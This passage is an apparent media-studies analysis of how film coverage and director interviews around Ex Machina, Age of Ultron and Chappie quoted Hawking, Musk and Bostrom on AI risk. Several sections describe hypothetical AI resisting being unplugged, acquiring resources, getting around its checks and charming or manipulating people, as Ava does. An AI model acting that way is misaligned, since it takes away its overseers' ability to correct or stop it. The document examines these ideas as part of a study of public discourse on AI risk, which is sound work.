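TheWrap, a site that covers the film business, gave the warnings only a clause in its feature after *Age of Ultron*'s opening weekend. It mentioned "technology executives and scholars" who had drawn attention by admitting that AI needs heavy human supervision, especially in weapons and self-driving cars. This presumably refers to Musk and Hawking, among others, though their famous remarks did not mention self-driving cars. Carlos Guestrin, an AI researcher at the University of Washington, then reassured readers that privacy policies had settled people's fears about the internet and that the same would happen with AI. His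 comparison addresses worries about personal data, but not the risk of a machine escaping control.

Other writers were simply looking forward to the films. Corry (2015), in the New Zealand Herald, assessed the year's robots under headings that included "Cute or Evil?" and "Feelings?", and judged Ultron to be "Evil up the wazoo". Bostrom's machine that calculates digits of pi would not register as a threat under those headings, since it is neither cute nor evil and may feel nothing. The Hooded Utilitarian's *Androids, and Cyborgs, and Robots, OH MY!*, a blog post from around New Year, concluded that people fear what their inventions may become and, underneath, fear becoming useless, as the elderly often do.

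Two of the eight articles came nearer to Bostrom's argument than several that named him, Hawking or Musk. The Hindu, an Indian newspaper, gave a rough account of a misspecified goal when it described Ultron, who is given a peacekeeping job and concludes that the only path to peace is human extinction. It then said that imprecise human language translates badly into the binary world of computers, where misunderstandings have cataclysmic results.

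In *Ask any robot*, an Austin American-Statesman feature on *Terminator Genisys*, Gallaga (2015) asked whether future robots would value humanity as people do, and why they should. He quoted Risto Miikkulainen, a computer scientist at the University of Texas, who called the extermination of humanity a "very, very unlikely course of events" because people always design smart machines to serve them. Bostrom also assumes that designers intend their machines to serve them, but worries that they may misspecify the machines' goals.

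### When the warning was the peg

A warning could also prompt an article about films. In December 2014, after Hawking's BBC interview, IBTimes UK listed seven films and series that it considered equally foreboding. The writer reasoned, half joking, that everyone should listen to Hawking but wouldn't, whereas they would drop everything to watch a good movie. The seven were the *Terminator*, *Matrix* and *Alien* series, *Tron: Legacy*, *Blade Runner*, *2001: A Space Odyssey* and *Age of Ultron*, which was still months from release.

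The feature mentioned Hawking's warning in part of one sentence and left out his reason for it. It described a different danger for each film, such as Skynet's nuclear war or machines that farm people for energy. The entry on *Blade Runner* even sided with the androids because they only want to be free.

SiliconANGLE's *The 3 most terrifying A.I. films of the last 3 years* (2015), a list published the week *Terminator Genisys* opened, quoted Hawking on machines that redesign themselves, but joked that Hawking might have picked up his views from watching *Terminator*. It contrasted his warning with the view of NASA scientists that nobody was close to such an AI, and pointed readers to a long-term Stanford study. It then said "we're not here to talk about reality today" and moved on to *Ex Machina*, *Her* and an episode of the television series *Black Mirror*.

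Linking Hawking's warnings to films did more damage in May 2015, because by then he had improved his argument. At the Zeitgeist conference in London he predicted that computers would overtake humans within 100 years and added that "we need to make sure the computers have goals aligned with ours". Aligning those goals was the researchers' central concern, and Hawking had not mentioned goals to the BBC. Silicon UK's *Robots To Seize Control In 100 Years, Says Stephen Hawking* quoted his remark about goals, but it opened with viewers of *Age of Ultron* shifting uncomfortably in their seats and said that humanity had "just 100 years left before the machines take over".

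Ubergizmo's *Stephen Hawking Predicts Robot Apocalypse Within 100 Years* (2015) went further. It opened with *2001*, *Terminator* and *Age of Ultron*, in which machines become sentient and try to destroy humanity, and reported that Hawking had predicted the same. Hawking had actually predicted that computers would become more capable than people, and he wanted work on their goals to prevent disaster. Both sites printed the quotation that contradicts their headlines.

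The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Spring's big movies* (2015) joked that each day brought startling gains in AI, which inspired movies about them, so that previews would soon write themselves. Big films take years to make, so the warnings of late 2014 came too late to have prompted the releases of early 2015. Journalists and publicists linked the films to the warnings because they were dealing with both at the same time.

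### The uses of a quotation

Reviewers of *Ex Machina* mostly cited the warnings to show that the film was topical. City AM, a London business newspaper, called it "timely" because everyone from Hawking to Musk was warning that superintelligent machines were about to slaughter people, though neither man had said that this was about to happen. Film Review Daily's *Ex Machina* followed Hawking's warning to the BBC with "Cue Garland's cautionary tale". Truthdig's *In ‘Ex Machina,’ a Robo Babe Raises Powerful Questions* opened with Musk's remark about summoning a demon. The reviewer for the BFI, the British Film Institute, connected the film with "current paranoid concerns" about AI and gave Hawking as the example. To show that the film was topical, a reviewer needed only a famous person who was worried, and could ignore the reasons for the worry or even consider it paranoid.

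By the time *Morgan* opened in September 2016, reviewers could allude to the warnings without naming Hawking, Musk or Bostrom. Time Out's reviewer began by asking whether people are "the gorillas to the machines' humans", a comparison that Bostrom uses, and credited nobody. Gone With The Twins' review opened with a reference to the year's many news articles about AI running away from its human overseers. Searching for *Morgan* with the names of Hawking and Musk brings up general remarks of this kind. This suggests that the subject had become familiar, though it may also mean that *Morgan* attracted less ambitious coverage.

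Six of the twenty articles cited the warnings to support the fears raised in a film. ScienceAlert conceded that *Age of Ultron* was "just a movie", but wrote that people should think seriously about the technology because Hawking and Musk believed super-smart machines might be humanity's downfall. The item, which promoted a video on the subject, also wrongly claimed that experts had "decided on a date" for machines to catch up with people.

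Huffington Post (2015) ran a list of five reasons to take AI seriously, made in partnership with *Terminator Genisys*. The writer quoted Hawking, asked whether this sounded like a line from a science fiction movie, and answered "Wrong". The writer acknowledged that scientists don't really fear a malevolent empire like Skynet, but described an American cyber-defence program and asked, "If that isn't Skynet in its real-life form, what is?" In Vator (2015), a technology news site, a writer who had seen 105 of the year's films quoted Hawking's reasoning at unusual length and placed Musk at the forefront of an "anti-AI movement", although Musk had invested in an AI company and had just funded AI research.

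A writer may also distort a quotation when using it for support, as E. Paul Zehr did in his essay on *Age of Ultron* for Discover magazine. Zehr quotes Musk's MIT remark with its hedge, "If I had to guess", intact. A few lines later, however, he sums up the *Transcendence* op-ed as a warning by Hawking that AI could be the "worst mistake in history". In the op-ed, the mistake was to dismiss highly intelligent machines as science fiction, but in Zehr's sentence it appears to be AI itself. His wording matches the version in The Independent, which included the whole sentence.

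Zehr's remedy, which is better than his quotation, comes from the computer scientist Susan Epstein, who proposed deliberately building less capable machines so that they have to work with people. In an earlier preview of *Age of Ultron*, Business Insider had changed the warning in another way, reporting that Hawking and Musk had warned about AI systems that someone might program to be malicious. That idea would suit a film villain, but it does not appear in their well-known statements of 2014.

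The physicist Marcelo Gleiser kept more of the argument in WYPR's *Are We To Become Gods, The Destroyers Of Our World?* (2015), an essay on *Ex Machina* for an NPR blog. He quoted Hawking and Musk, then used the gorilla comparison from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*: people can decide whether gorillas live or die, and an advanced AI could do the same to people. The comparison explains why superior intelligence would give a machine power, but not why it would use that power against anyone. To explain that, Gleiser asked readers to picture a conscious machine with feelings, though Bostrom's argument doesn't depend on machines having either.

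He also thought the film showed a possibility that most philosophical and scientific analyses missed. A clever machine could work out what people find beautiful and make itself so irresistible that they would be unable to destroy it, even though they knew they should. The *Transcendence* op-ed had mentioned machines that manipulate leaders, but a film can make an audience feel the effect of such manipulation.

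Gleiser had reviewed Bostrom's book on the same blog seven months earlier. Gleiser (2014) retold Bostrom's fable of some sparrows who think of raising an owl to help them and guard them against the neighbour's cat. A minority object that nobody knows how to tame an owl, but others go off to look for an egg. The fable's lesson is that the sparrows should learn to control something stronger than they are before they bring it home. Gleiser had room for this lesson in the book review, but his film piece gave Bostrom only one sentence, about gorillas.

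Four articles presented the warnings as one side of a debate. The fullest is *Bow Down Humans! Could an Evil AI Like Ultron Become Our Master?*, published by the Motion Picture Association, the Hollywood studios' trade body. It sets James Barrat, a documentary maker who had written a book on the dangers of AI, against two AI researchers at the University of Washington. Barrat mentioned that Hawking, Musk and Bill Gates were worried, and he also explained why a superintelligence could be dangerous. He said it would probably have a drive to survive and would not want anyone to unplug it, and that it would pursue its goals powerfully and acquire resources. This idea is known as instrumental convergence, and no other article in the sample explains it as well.

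Barrat's practical example was weaker. In August 2012 an error by the trading firm Knight Capital's algorithms cost $460 million, which shows that automated systems can make expensive mistakes but has little to do with a drive to survive. The two researchers disagreed with him for other reasons. Hannaneh Hajishirzi did not think that AI would "eventually turn evil" and expected no machine capable of acting against its designers for at least 25 years. Daniel Weld considered it "pretty far fetched" that a system would acquire free will and motivation and try to hurt people. He worried more about cybercrime, biotechnology and even asteroids.

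The argument about time is a serious objection to treating the problem as urgent. The remarks about evil and free will respond to the headline's question about "an Evil AI Like Ultron", not to Barrat, who had mentioned neither. Because the discussion was framed around the film, the researchers spent part of their space refuting its villain.

An essay on *Ex Machina* in The Conversation, a site where academics write for the public, disagreed with Gates, Musk and "Stephen Hawkins" [sic], whose statements it said had given credence to the *Terminator* idea of machines turning on humanity. It described the Future of Life Institute as a pitch for research money "with the trappings of a semi-religious cult", but called the institute's research paper more restrained and quoted a line about overall scepticism towards an intelligence explosion. According to the essay, journalists had ignored such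 nuances and seized on killer robots.

That criticism of the press is fair. The essay's practical argument, that Ava would have to spend her time plugged in because a phone battery barely lasts a day, is less convincing. Battery life limits a walking robot, but a program in a data centre has mains power.

In *Building Ultron*, a post on the Society for Neuroscience's public website, Godwin (2015) used the warning to correct the film. He wrote that Ultron has a human-like ego and outlandish motives, and that neither the film nor the comics "get the threat quite right". A real superintelligence, he argued, might be impenetrable to human logic. It might also be patient, since it would not age, and could prefer subtle nudges over many lifetimes to a dramatic fight. Godwin cited Bostrom for the idea that such a mind could quickly surpass humanity and stand to people as people do to monkeys. He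 asked whether an AI would be any less likely than people to destroy an ecosystem "in service of a computational directive", which is close to the problem of a misspecified goal. His ending was closer to the film's view, however, suggesting that AIs "raised" by people would be less likely to hate them.

### The count

The table lists the twenty articles. An article counts as giving a reason if the writer or someone quoted describes at least one step by which cleverer machines could lead to loss of control or harm.

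| Source | Date | Film | Who is named, and which quotation | Reason given | AI researcher or dissenter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBTimes UK | Dec 2014 | Seven films and series | Hawking: BBC remark, paraphrased | None | None |
| The Hooded Utilitarian | About New Year 2015 | Four 2015 films | Nobody | None | None |
| Corry | Early 2015 | Five 2015 films | Nobody | None | None |
| Scientific American | Mar 2015 | *Chappie* | Hawking, Musk, Bostrom: no quotation | None | Unnamed researchers dissent |
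| The Conversation | Mar 2015 | *Chappie* | Hawking: BBC; Musk: "biggest existential threat" | Self-rewriting machines compete for resources | None |
| The Conversation | Spring 2015 | *Ex Machina* | Hawking, Musk: no quotation | Machines teach themselves to be superintelligent | The writer dissents |
| O'Sullivan | Spring 2015 | *Ex Machina* | Nobody | None | Garland relays experts' doubts |
| Den of Geek | Spring 2015 | *Age of Ultron* and others | Nobody | None | None |
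| Motion Picture Association | Spring 2015 | *Age of Ultron* | Hawking, Musk: no quotation | Drive to survive, need for resources | Hajishirzi and Weld dissent |
| ScreenCrush | About 1 May 2015 | *Age of Ultron* and others | Nobody | None | None |
| Zehr | 1 May 2015 | *Age of Ultron* | Hawking: "worst mistake in history"; Musk: MIT remark | Software learns beyond its programming | Epstein's proposal |
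| TheWrap | May 2015 | *Age of Ultron*, *Ex Machina* | Nobody | None | Guestrin, optimistic |
| Godwin | 3 May 2015 | *Age of Ultron* | Bostrom: one word, "telescoping" | Self-improvement; harm in pursuit of a directive | None |
| WYPR | 6 May 2015 | *Ex Machina* | Hawking: BBC; Musk: "summoning the demon"; Bostrom: gorillas, paraphrased | The cleverer species decides | None |
| ScienceAlert | 2015 | *Age of Ultron* | Hawking, Musk: paraphrased | None | None |
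| Huffington Post | 9 June 2015 | *Terminator Genisys* | Hawking: BBC; Musk: his gift | None | None |
| The Hindu | Mid-2015 | *Age of Ultron* and others | Nobody | Machines misread imprecise language | None |
| SiliconANGLE | 29 June 2015 | *Ex Machina* and others | Hawking: BBC | Machines redesign themselves | NASA scientists dissent |
| Gallaga | July 2015 | *Terminator Genisys* | Nobody | Machines reprogram themselves and undo human checks | Miikkulainen dissents |
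| Vator | Dec 2015 | *Age of Ultron*, *Ex Machina*, *Chappie* | Hawking: BBC; Musk: "biggest existential threat" | Machines redesign themselves faster than people evolve | None |

Twelve articles name at least one of the three men. Hawking appears in eleven, Musk in nine, and Bostrom, whose book Musk had recommended, in three. Gates, who had said on Reddit that he agreed with Musk, appears in four. Six articles quote Hawking, five of them using the BBC interview, and four quote Musk. None quotes a full sentence by Bostrom.

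All three articles that name Bostrom are science writing, by an editor at Scientific American, a physicist on a blog about science and culture, and a contributor to the neuroscience society's site. The entertainment writers never mention him. His book was a best-seller, so obscurity can't be the whole reason. Hawking and Musk had each produced a frightening sentence that stood on its own, while Bostrom's argument depends on several steps that sound harmless or odd individually, such as imagining a machine whose goal is to count digits of pi.

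Ten articles give some reason for the danger. Six explain only how a machine might become powerful, in most cases by improving or reprogramming itself. The other four (Godwin, The Hindu, the Motion Picture Association and The Conversation on *Chappie*) also hint at why it might then act against people. None explains that a machine's intelligence and goals are separate matters, which is the starting point of Bostrom's argument.

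Eight of the twenty articles include a dissenter or a researcher's view, but only three quote AI researchers directly, and all four researchers quoted were reassuring. Russell, the one AI researcher who had signed the *Transcendence* op-ed, does not appear in any of the twenty. Readers of this coverage would reasonably have concluded that the warnings came from famous people outside the field and that AI experts were not worried.

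The sample is too small to show how common any of this was in the press as a whole. The search terms included the men's names, so the proportion of articles that mention them is certainly too high. The comparison between Hawking, Musk and Bostrom is more reliable because the search used all three names, but a few more articles could still change the ratios. The sample includes only English-language articles that are still online, and no second coder checked borderline decisions, such as whether a self-improving machine counts as a reason. The articles also don't show how many people read them or what those readers believed afterwards.

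### Bostrom's argument and the *Chappie* essay

Seth Fletcher, an editor at Scientific American, went to see *Chappie* wondering what it had to say about whether people should embrace AI or fear it. In *What Chappie Says, and Doesn't Say, About Artificial Intelligence*, he wrote that he enjoyed it as a loud, silly action film. He found the beginnings of an idea in it, that robots will become whatever people make them, since the gang turns Chappie into a criminal while his maker pulls him in a more righteous direction. But he thought a larger message, that human beings are "irredeemably rotten" and the robot is good, was too simplistic to count as an argument about AI.

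Fletcher then summarized the real debate in two sentences. Musk, Hawking and Bostrom warned that superintelligent machines could pose an existential threat, while "AI researchers and experts" considered these fears misplaced. As evidence that the technology was moving quickly, he described a program that Google's DeepMind had reported in *Nature* the week before. It had taught itself to play 49 old Atari video games and had matched human players on about half of them. Fletcher admitted that this was a long way from Chappie or Skynet, but concluded that it made the discussion of AI's risks "not paranoid, frivolous, or fantastical".

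Fletcher keeps Bostrom's conclusion and its hedge, writing that the machines "could" pose a threat. Fletcher also keeps Bostrom's claim that the subject deserves serious attention, and supports it with research where other writers used a celebrity's reputation. But Fletcher leaves out all the steps that lead to Bostrom's conclusion, which are that a machine might have almost any goal, that different goals favour the same dangerous means, and that good behaviour during testing proves little.

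The film's best idea could have led to one of those steps. If robots become whatever people make them, it matters whether people can make them what they intend, and Bostrom thinks a simple goal would be much easier to build in than human values. *Chappie* avoids the difficulty because its robot has a childlike mind that picks up loyalty and conscience from the people around it. The Atari program was an equally good opening. It learned from rewards, in this case the game's score, which raises Russell's point that someone has to define them. A program that pursues only points is harmless in a video game, but Fletcher could have asked what a far more capable one would do with a badly chosen score in the real world. That would have made the argument without mentioning consciousness or Skynet.

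Fletcher's division of the two sides is also misleading. It puts "AI researchers and experts" on the side that found the fears misplaced, when Russell and many other AI researchers had signed the open letter on AI safety two months earlier. The choice between embracing AI and fearing it also doesn't fit Bostrom, who did not oppose the technology. Fletcher was writing a short essay about an action film and didn't need to explain Bostrom's views at length. But if a well-informed editor at a science magazine kept only the conclusion, an entertainment reporter probably wouldn't have kept more.

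### One essay in three places

Luke Moffett, a law lecturer at Queen's University Belfast, wrote the other *Chappie* essay, for The Conversation. He discussed the legal rules that might restrain robots and the rights robots might deserve. Under the subheading "Biggest threat to humanity?" he quoted Hawking's BBC remarks, mentioned Gates, and reported that Musk had given $10 million because he considered AI "our 'biggest existential threat'".

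Moffett explained these fears through the technological singularity, the idea that advances in AI will overtake human evolution. Machines able to rewrite their own programming might become all-powerful, he wrote, "leaving us as unwanted competitors for scarce resources". That phrase contains more of Bostrom's argument than most of the sampled coverage does, because it gives a motive that involves no hatred. Moffett also came close to Bostrom's argument when he discussed Isaac Asimov's fictional Three Laws of Robotics, doubting that anyone could write laws in which a machine of enormous processing power would find no loopholes. His solution was to program robots with "an innate respect for human life", but researchers didn't know how to do that.

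The World Economic Forum, which runs the annual meeting of political and business leaders in Davos, republished Moffett's essay in March 2015. The text was the same, but the new title, *Do robots need rights?*, stressed the robots' side of the question. The essay appeared with a photograph of Honda's walking robot Asimo and a note that publication did not imply endorsement. The forum probably brought the argument to readers who would not have opened a film page, though no readership figures exist to confirm it.

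TechCentral, a South African technology site, ran it on 13 March as *Chappie, Hollywood and the ethics of AI*, and added that the film was opening in South African cinemas that weekend. Its editors made small style changes and removed two subheadings, including the one about the threat to humanity, which was phrased as a question. They also inserted a photograph of Musk captioned "AI is mankind's biggest existential threat".

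Musk had offered this at MIT as a guess. Moffett quoted three words of it as Musk's settled opinion, and the caption then stated that opinion as fact. The picture's position added to the confusion. It sits within the passage on autonomous weapons, directly above a paragraph that begins "These fears are seen in Chappie" and describes an attack by the Moose, the film's heavily armed police machine. A person controls the Moose remotely, so a reader who went from the caption to the scene would have mistaken a man's ordinary misuse of a weapon for the danger Musk had in mind.

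## What directors and film advisers said about Hawking and Musk

Interviewers also brought up Hawking's and Musk's warnings, usually by asking the people who made the films to respond. Alex Garland, the writer and director of *Ex Machina*, was asked most often. He was promoting the film in Britain in January 2015 and in the United States that spring, when Hawking's BBC interview and Musk's gift were still recent.

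### The question

In HuffPost's *Director Alex Garland on Ex Machina*, which a contributor posted when the film reached American cinemas, the interviewer opened by saying that Hawking and Musk had been "warning us that AI is bad news" and asked Garland for "your take on their take". The technology site Motherboard asked whether making the film had changed his views, now that "people like Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking" were worried. In Popular Science's *Writer/Director Alex Garland Discusses His Latest AI-Inspired Film ‘Ex Machina’*, the interviewer asked whether he shared the two men's belief "that we should be afraid of the robots to come". The entertainment site Hypable asked only whether he thought AI would be an improvement, and Garland brought up Hawking and Musk himself.

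The interviewers asked whether people should be afraid but left out why Hawking and Musk were. Musk had given a reason in October 2014, two weeks before he spoke at MIT. Fortune's *Elon Musk says your spam filter might kill you* (2014) reports that he told the writer Walter Isaacson that AI would have a very bad effect if a machine could keep improving itself and its utility function "is something that's detrimental to humanity". This is close to Bostrom's worry about misspecified goals and doesn't involve consciousness. But Fortune's writer introduced the remark with HAL, Skynet and *The Matrix*, describing them as stories of machines that become sentient and decide to wipe out humanity, and the press went on to quote his remark about the demon instead.

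Hawking made his clearest statement in October 2015, after these interviews, when he answered questions on Reddit. The World Economic Forum's *Stephen Hawking* (2015) reproduced his reply to someone who asked whether AI was evil: "The real risk with AI isn't malice but competence." He compared humanity to ants whose anthill is in the way of a hydroelectric project run by someone who has nothing against ants.

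### Garland's answers

Garland told HuffPost that he didn't want to comment on Hawking's view because "quotes get de-contextualized" and the famous line came from a bigger and more complex argument. The interviewer didn't ask what that argument was, and Garland moved on to his own opinion. Few of the reviewers who used the line were as careful about its context.

He wanted strong AI to exist, meaning a self-aware machine rather than the programs in phones and video games, though he thought it hazardous. He argued that if people can build a sentient machine, someone will, so it is pointless to debate whether they should and more useful to ask how to deal with the machine once it exists. Hawking's co-authors and Bostrom could have accepted most of this. They also wanted people to prepare for a machine that might well be built, but they thought much of the work had to be done beforehand, because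 a machine cleverer than its makers might not let them correct it.

Garland often compared AI to nuclear power, which he preferred to fossil fuels even though it could destroy the world. He told Popular Science that humanity had survived nuclear technology through "a system of checks and balances", and he assumed that AI could have one too. The researchers doubted that it could. The checks on reactors and bombs restrain the people who run them, whereas the machine Bostrom described might itself try to get around its checks.

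Garland also compared AI to a child. In The Independent's *Alex Garland's 'Ex Machina'*, he said that creating a conscious machine raises broadly the same ethical questions as having children, which people do all the time. Bray, in *Alex Garland on Artificial Intelligence*, quotes him asking what meaningful difference there would be between a child's consciousness and a machine's, if the machine's were of the same kind as ours. The comparison works well for what people would owe the machine, but it is less reassuring about what the machine would do, because children inherit human feelings and grow up to be about as powerful as everyone else. Garland accepted part of this in Scientific American's *The Inner Lives of Robots*, saying that a self-aware AI "is not going to be like a human".

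Alex Garland, the director of Ex Machina, sympathised with Ava, the robot. He told Motherboard that she is the film's protagonist, although he had set it up so that viewers would think it was the programmer. He described her to Popular Science as a sentient prisoner who has to act in a way that gets her out. Her behaviour also illustrates one of Bostrom's warnings, since she charms the man testing her for as long as she needs him, then abandons him. A machine with no feelings might do the same, which none of the interviewers mentioned.

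Garland told Motherboard, "I'm much more distrustful of people than I am of AIs." He told The Washington Free Beacon that Ex Machina was paranoid "not about AIs, but about big tech companies". He told Scientific American that the run of AI films came from anxiety about surveillance. Edward Snowden's disclosures about government spying came out after production had begun. Before that, someone involved in financing the film had doubted that audiences would believe a phone could gather so much data about its owner, but had not questioned the walking, talking robot.

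Garland compared the companies to NASA in the 1960s. He badly wanted their work done, but thought that anything so powerful needed watching. His concern was the short-term question in the *Transcendence* op-ed, who controls AI. He had much less to say about the op-ed's long-term question, whether anyone could control it.

Alex Garland called himself "just an interested layman" in Popular Science and said that he got lost when the material got too technical. He started reading about AI because of a long argument with a friend, who agreed with the mathematical physicist Roger Penrose that something about consciousness would rule out a sentient machine. Garland instinctively disliked the idea, though he told Scientific American that it was ridiculous to think of him arguing against Penrose. He wrote the first draft of Ex Machina about four years before its American release, well before Musk's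 tweets. The film grew out of a dispute about whether machines can be conscious, but interviewers were asking Garland to settle a different dispute, about whether AI is dangerous.

### The scientists who advised on *Ex Machina*

The film had two scientific advisers. Murray Shanahan, a professor of cognitive robotics at Imperial College London, had written *Embodiment and the Inner Life*, which helped give Garland the idea. Adam Rutherford was a geneticist and science broadcaster. Garland sent Shanahan and a few others the script because he regretted not having the science of his earlier film *Sunshine* checked properly.

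Garland told Scientific American about one correction, which concerned consciousness. A reader pointed out that the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person, only works if the judge can't see which is which. Garland then wrote a speech in which a character explains that Ava would pass a Turing test, and that the real question is whether she is self-aware. This made the film more accurate about the test than some of the articles about the film. The Independent's interviewer, for example, described the test as a way of finding out whether a machine might be conscious.

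The Independent's article quoted Hawking's BBC interview and Musk's remark about the demon. It said Garland, unusually for a film-maker, "fundamentally disagrees with the AI scare-mongering". Rutherford was blunter about Hawking, saying, "I don't think he knows what he's talking about." He thought dystopias in popular culture shape people's ideas about AI, and he didn't believe humans would suddenly have to bow to "computer overlords". If people made a machine with a consciousness like their own, he asked, shouldn't it have the same rights?

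Rutherford fairly pointed out that Hawking was not an expert on AI, but Rutherford wasn't one either. His reasons also didn't address Hawking's point about machines that redesign themselves, which the article had just quoted. A machine can do that without deserving rights or wanting to be anyone's overlord. Yet Rutherford wasn't complacent. He said that Google and other big companies were aggressively buying AI start-ups, that he sometimes wondered what they were up to, and that a democracy needed to discuss it.

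Shanahan wanted a debate too. He said it was easy to be "premature and alarmist", but called AI "a completely unregulated part of our society" and didn't know whether he wanted governments, companies or private individuals to own creatures like Ava. Overall, he was excited about them. He thought engineers could build her body in 10 or 15 years, but that making her conscious would need a couple of conceptual breakthroughs.

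The Sunday Post, a Scottish newspaper, interviewed both advisers and began by asking, "If Stephen Hawking is correct, how long has the human race got left?" Shanahan answered "a good long while". He saw no real prospect of anything like Ava within ten years, but quite a good chance of human-level AI within a hundred. He said the question then would be whether it was "friendly or hostile", and that this was up to AI researchers and the companies involved. A hostile machine still sounds like a film villain, but Shanahan came about as close as anyone in these interviews to the researchers' main concern, because he made the machine's attitude depend on how people build it.

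Shanahan was also the only one to mention Bostrom, who he said had written at length about ways human-level AI could go horribly wrong. He complained that Musk's and Hawking's statements gave the impression that it was about to happen, and that the media didn't always report the timescales. For example, he said Bostrom himself expected human-level AI to take 100 years. That was a long estimate for someone worried about the subject. The median guess in the poll at the Puerto Rico conference, which Shanahan had attended that month, was decades earlier.

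Neither newspaper mentioned that Shanahan had just spent several days in Puerto Rico discussing AI safety with people who shared Hawking's concern. The Independent did report that the film's other scientist thought Hawking was talking nonsense.

### *Chappie* and *Age of Ultron*

Neill Blomkamp, the director of *Chappie*, also appeared on the opposite side from Hawking and Musk. *Many scientists dismiss the fear of robots* (Sherman, 2015), a Fortune article published the day before the film opened, put Gates, Hawking and Musk in one camp and introduced the other partly through Blomkamp. He had told NBC News that something with 1,000 times human intelligence, "looking at the same problems that we look at", would bring immeasurable benefits. The article then turned to five academics and technologists who thought the worries were overblown.

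The *Transcendence* op-ed had been just as hopeful about the benefits of AI, so Blomkamp's optimism wasn't really a reply to it. His optimism depends on the machine working on the same problems as people, and Bostrom argues that greater intelligence doesn't guarantee this.

Blomkamp explained himself more fully at a New York press conference, which Collider transcribed. He reasoned that evolution had turned carbon and water into something that thinks, so nothing in physics stops people from building a better thinker, perhaps with "a brain the size of this room". The op-ed had started from the same claim about physics, but Blomkamp added that altruism and empathy are useful in evolution, and concluded that a machine might "empathize to a far greater degree than we can".

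That last step is doubtful. Natural selection may have favoured altruism in animals that lived together and needed each other, but engineers don't have to put a machine through the same process. But Blomkamp offered the idea only as a possibility, to counter the assumption that a robot has to start a nuclear war, and it is a reasonable one. He also said that making the film had left him less sure that humans could create the kind of AI shown in films.

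His actors gave less theoretical answers. Hugh Jackman recalled that people had expected trains to end civilisation and called his own optimism "maybe naive". Sharlto Copley, who played Chappie, took the warning more seriously, though he answered with a joke. When he and the others were asked what they would want a robot of their own to do, he said, "I would just like mine not to kill me," and added that he would be a little nervous if it realized that it was superior.

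Joss Whedon, the director of *Age of Ultron*, talked about AI to Entertainment Weekly in December 2014, for the trend piece that left out the warnings. *Joss Whedon Comments On Artificial Intelligence Aspect Of AVENGERS* (DCMarvelFreshman, 2014), a post on a fan site, presented his remarks as an answer to whether AI will destroy us all. But he had said that AI had become "our new Frankenstein myth", in which a creature made in our image wants to kill its father. He was pleased that Ultron was "bonkers", with the knowledge of 3,000 years of history and the temperament of a sulking teenager. CinemaBlend's *What Will Dominate The Future Of Movies, According To Joss Whedon* repeated the remarks. Ultron's resentment is the sort of motive that Hawking later told Reddit users not to worry about.

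The cast's comments were closer to the warnings. In Associated Press interviews, nine actors said what they embraced and feared in technology, and two of them mentioned Musk. One thought it was no accident that the film had appeared just as Musk and Hawking were speaking out, and was worried about automated weapons. Another said, "If Elon Musk says it's the end of humanity, then I'm scared," and gave no reason beyond Musk's name. Many of the features had also offered nothing more than his name. The other actors talked mostly about phones, email, television and robots that could change nappies.

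### What the publicity supplied

Garland told HuffPost that "if I'm not out trying to sell a movie, I'm silent, essentially." He was explaining why he had stayed out of a fan campaign for a sequel to *Dredd*, but his remark also explains the timing of the interviews. Directors were available when they had a film to promote, and in early 2015 the warnings were an obvious topic for a short interview.

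The publicity also brought in scientists. The Independent interviewed Garland the morning after a screening of *Ex Machina* for scientists, which he said had terrified him. After the screening, Demis Hassabis, the founder of DeepMind, had suggested that they go to dinner, and the interviewer took this as proof that the film was topical. Garland described Hassabis as "actively trying to develop artificial consciousness", although DeepMind's Atari program had nothing to do with consciousness. Hassabis could have told the interviewer a good deal about AI safety, but the article presented him only as an admirer of the film and didn't mention that he had helped to organise the Puerto Rico conference.

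In his Scientific American essay on *Chappie*, Seth Fletcher reported that the film's publicists were offering interviews with a Caltech roboticist who had not consulted on it. He saw the offer as a sign that they wanted people to take the film's AI seriously. The offer also shows that a film could gain scientific backing after it was finished.

Other publicity was more ordinary:

- Film4 Productions published Bray's interview on its own website. Bray called Garland's position on machine rights "sound logic".
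- TIME's *Ex Machina Director Alex Garland May Be Summer’s Most Inventive Filmmaker* ran an exclusive promotional video with its interview, in the week that the film expanded to 2,000 American screens.
- The website ScriptPhD combined an enthusiastic review with a question-and-answer session from a Los Angeles screening.
- Prindle, in *Will AI be dangerous or benign?*, interviewed Garland by phone for the technology site Digital Trends to mark the release. The headline gave the director's answer as "It's up to us".

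The studios supplied directors, clips and experts, and the reporters already had the quotations. None of this shows that a studio asked reporters to bring up Hawking or Musk. The films and the warnings had become so closely associated that, after Musk's MIT remark, The Mary Sue's *Elon Musk Is Afraid We Might Create Ultron* joked that whoever came up with this viral marketing for *Age of Ultron* deserved a raise.

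In an interview, Bray asked Garland if he agreed with the tagline of *Ex Machina*, "There is nothing more human than the will to survive." Garland laughed and said no, because a dog can show a will to survive. Bostrom would have disagreed with the tagline more strongly, since he expected almost any machine with a goal to try to preserve itself.

Most outlets interviewed the director when a film came out, but a release could also lead reporters to a researcher. On 10 April 2015, the day *Ex Machina* opened in the United States, Science Friday's radio segment *The Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2015) spent 28 minutes on warnings by Musk, Gates and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. Its guests included Stuart Russell, and its web page linked to a review of the film. Science Friday had used *Transcendence* in much the same way a year earlier.

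### From goals to rights

The table shows how the warnings came up in eight of Garland's interviews and what he said about the danger.

| Interview | How the subject came up | Garland on the danger | What he stressed instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Independent | The article quotes Hawking and Musk | Nothing inherently bad about a conscious machine | Making one is like having a child |
| HuffPost | The question names both | Dangerous, with huge benefits | Planning for something inevitable |
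| Hypable | Garland names both | Their warning is potentially reasonable | How people use it; tech companies |
| Motherboard | The question names both | It could be dangerous | People are scarier |
| Popular Science | The question names both | Caution is correct, and alarm may be | Rights; checks and balances |
| Scientific American | The interviewer says that he fears AI less than others do | Potentially dangerous, as a "statement of fact" | Rights; surveillance |
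| TIME | The question is whether AI will overtake humanity | Plausible, and the worried aren't paranoid | Oversight of powerful companies |
| Bray | The article is about machine rights | Finds the anxiety confusing | The same rights as a child |

Garland accepted in six of the eight interviews that AI might be dangerous. He rejected the alarm but not the warnings, although The Independent's readers could easily have thought he rejected the warnings too. The interviews presented the warnings as short quotations from famous men, without the reasoning, and then gave Garland several paragraphs to explain why he was calm. Readers new to the subject would probably have found him more persuasive, because only he got to make an argument.

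Garland divided AI into phone assistants and video games on one side and conscious machines on the other. This left out the kind of system Bostrom was most concerned about, one that is very capable and feels nothing. Because the machine was now conscious by definition, the subject also shifted naturally from what it was trying to achieve to how people should treat it.

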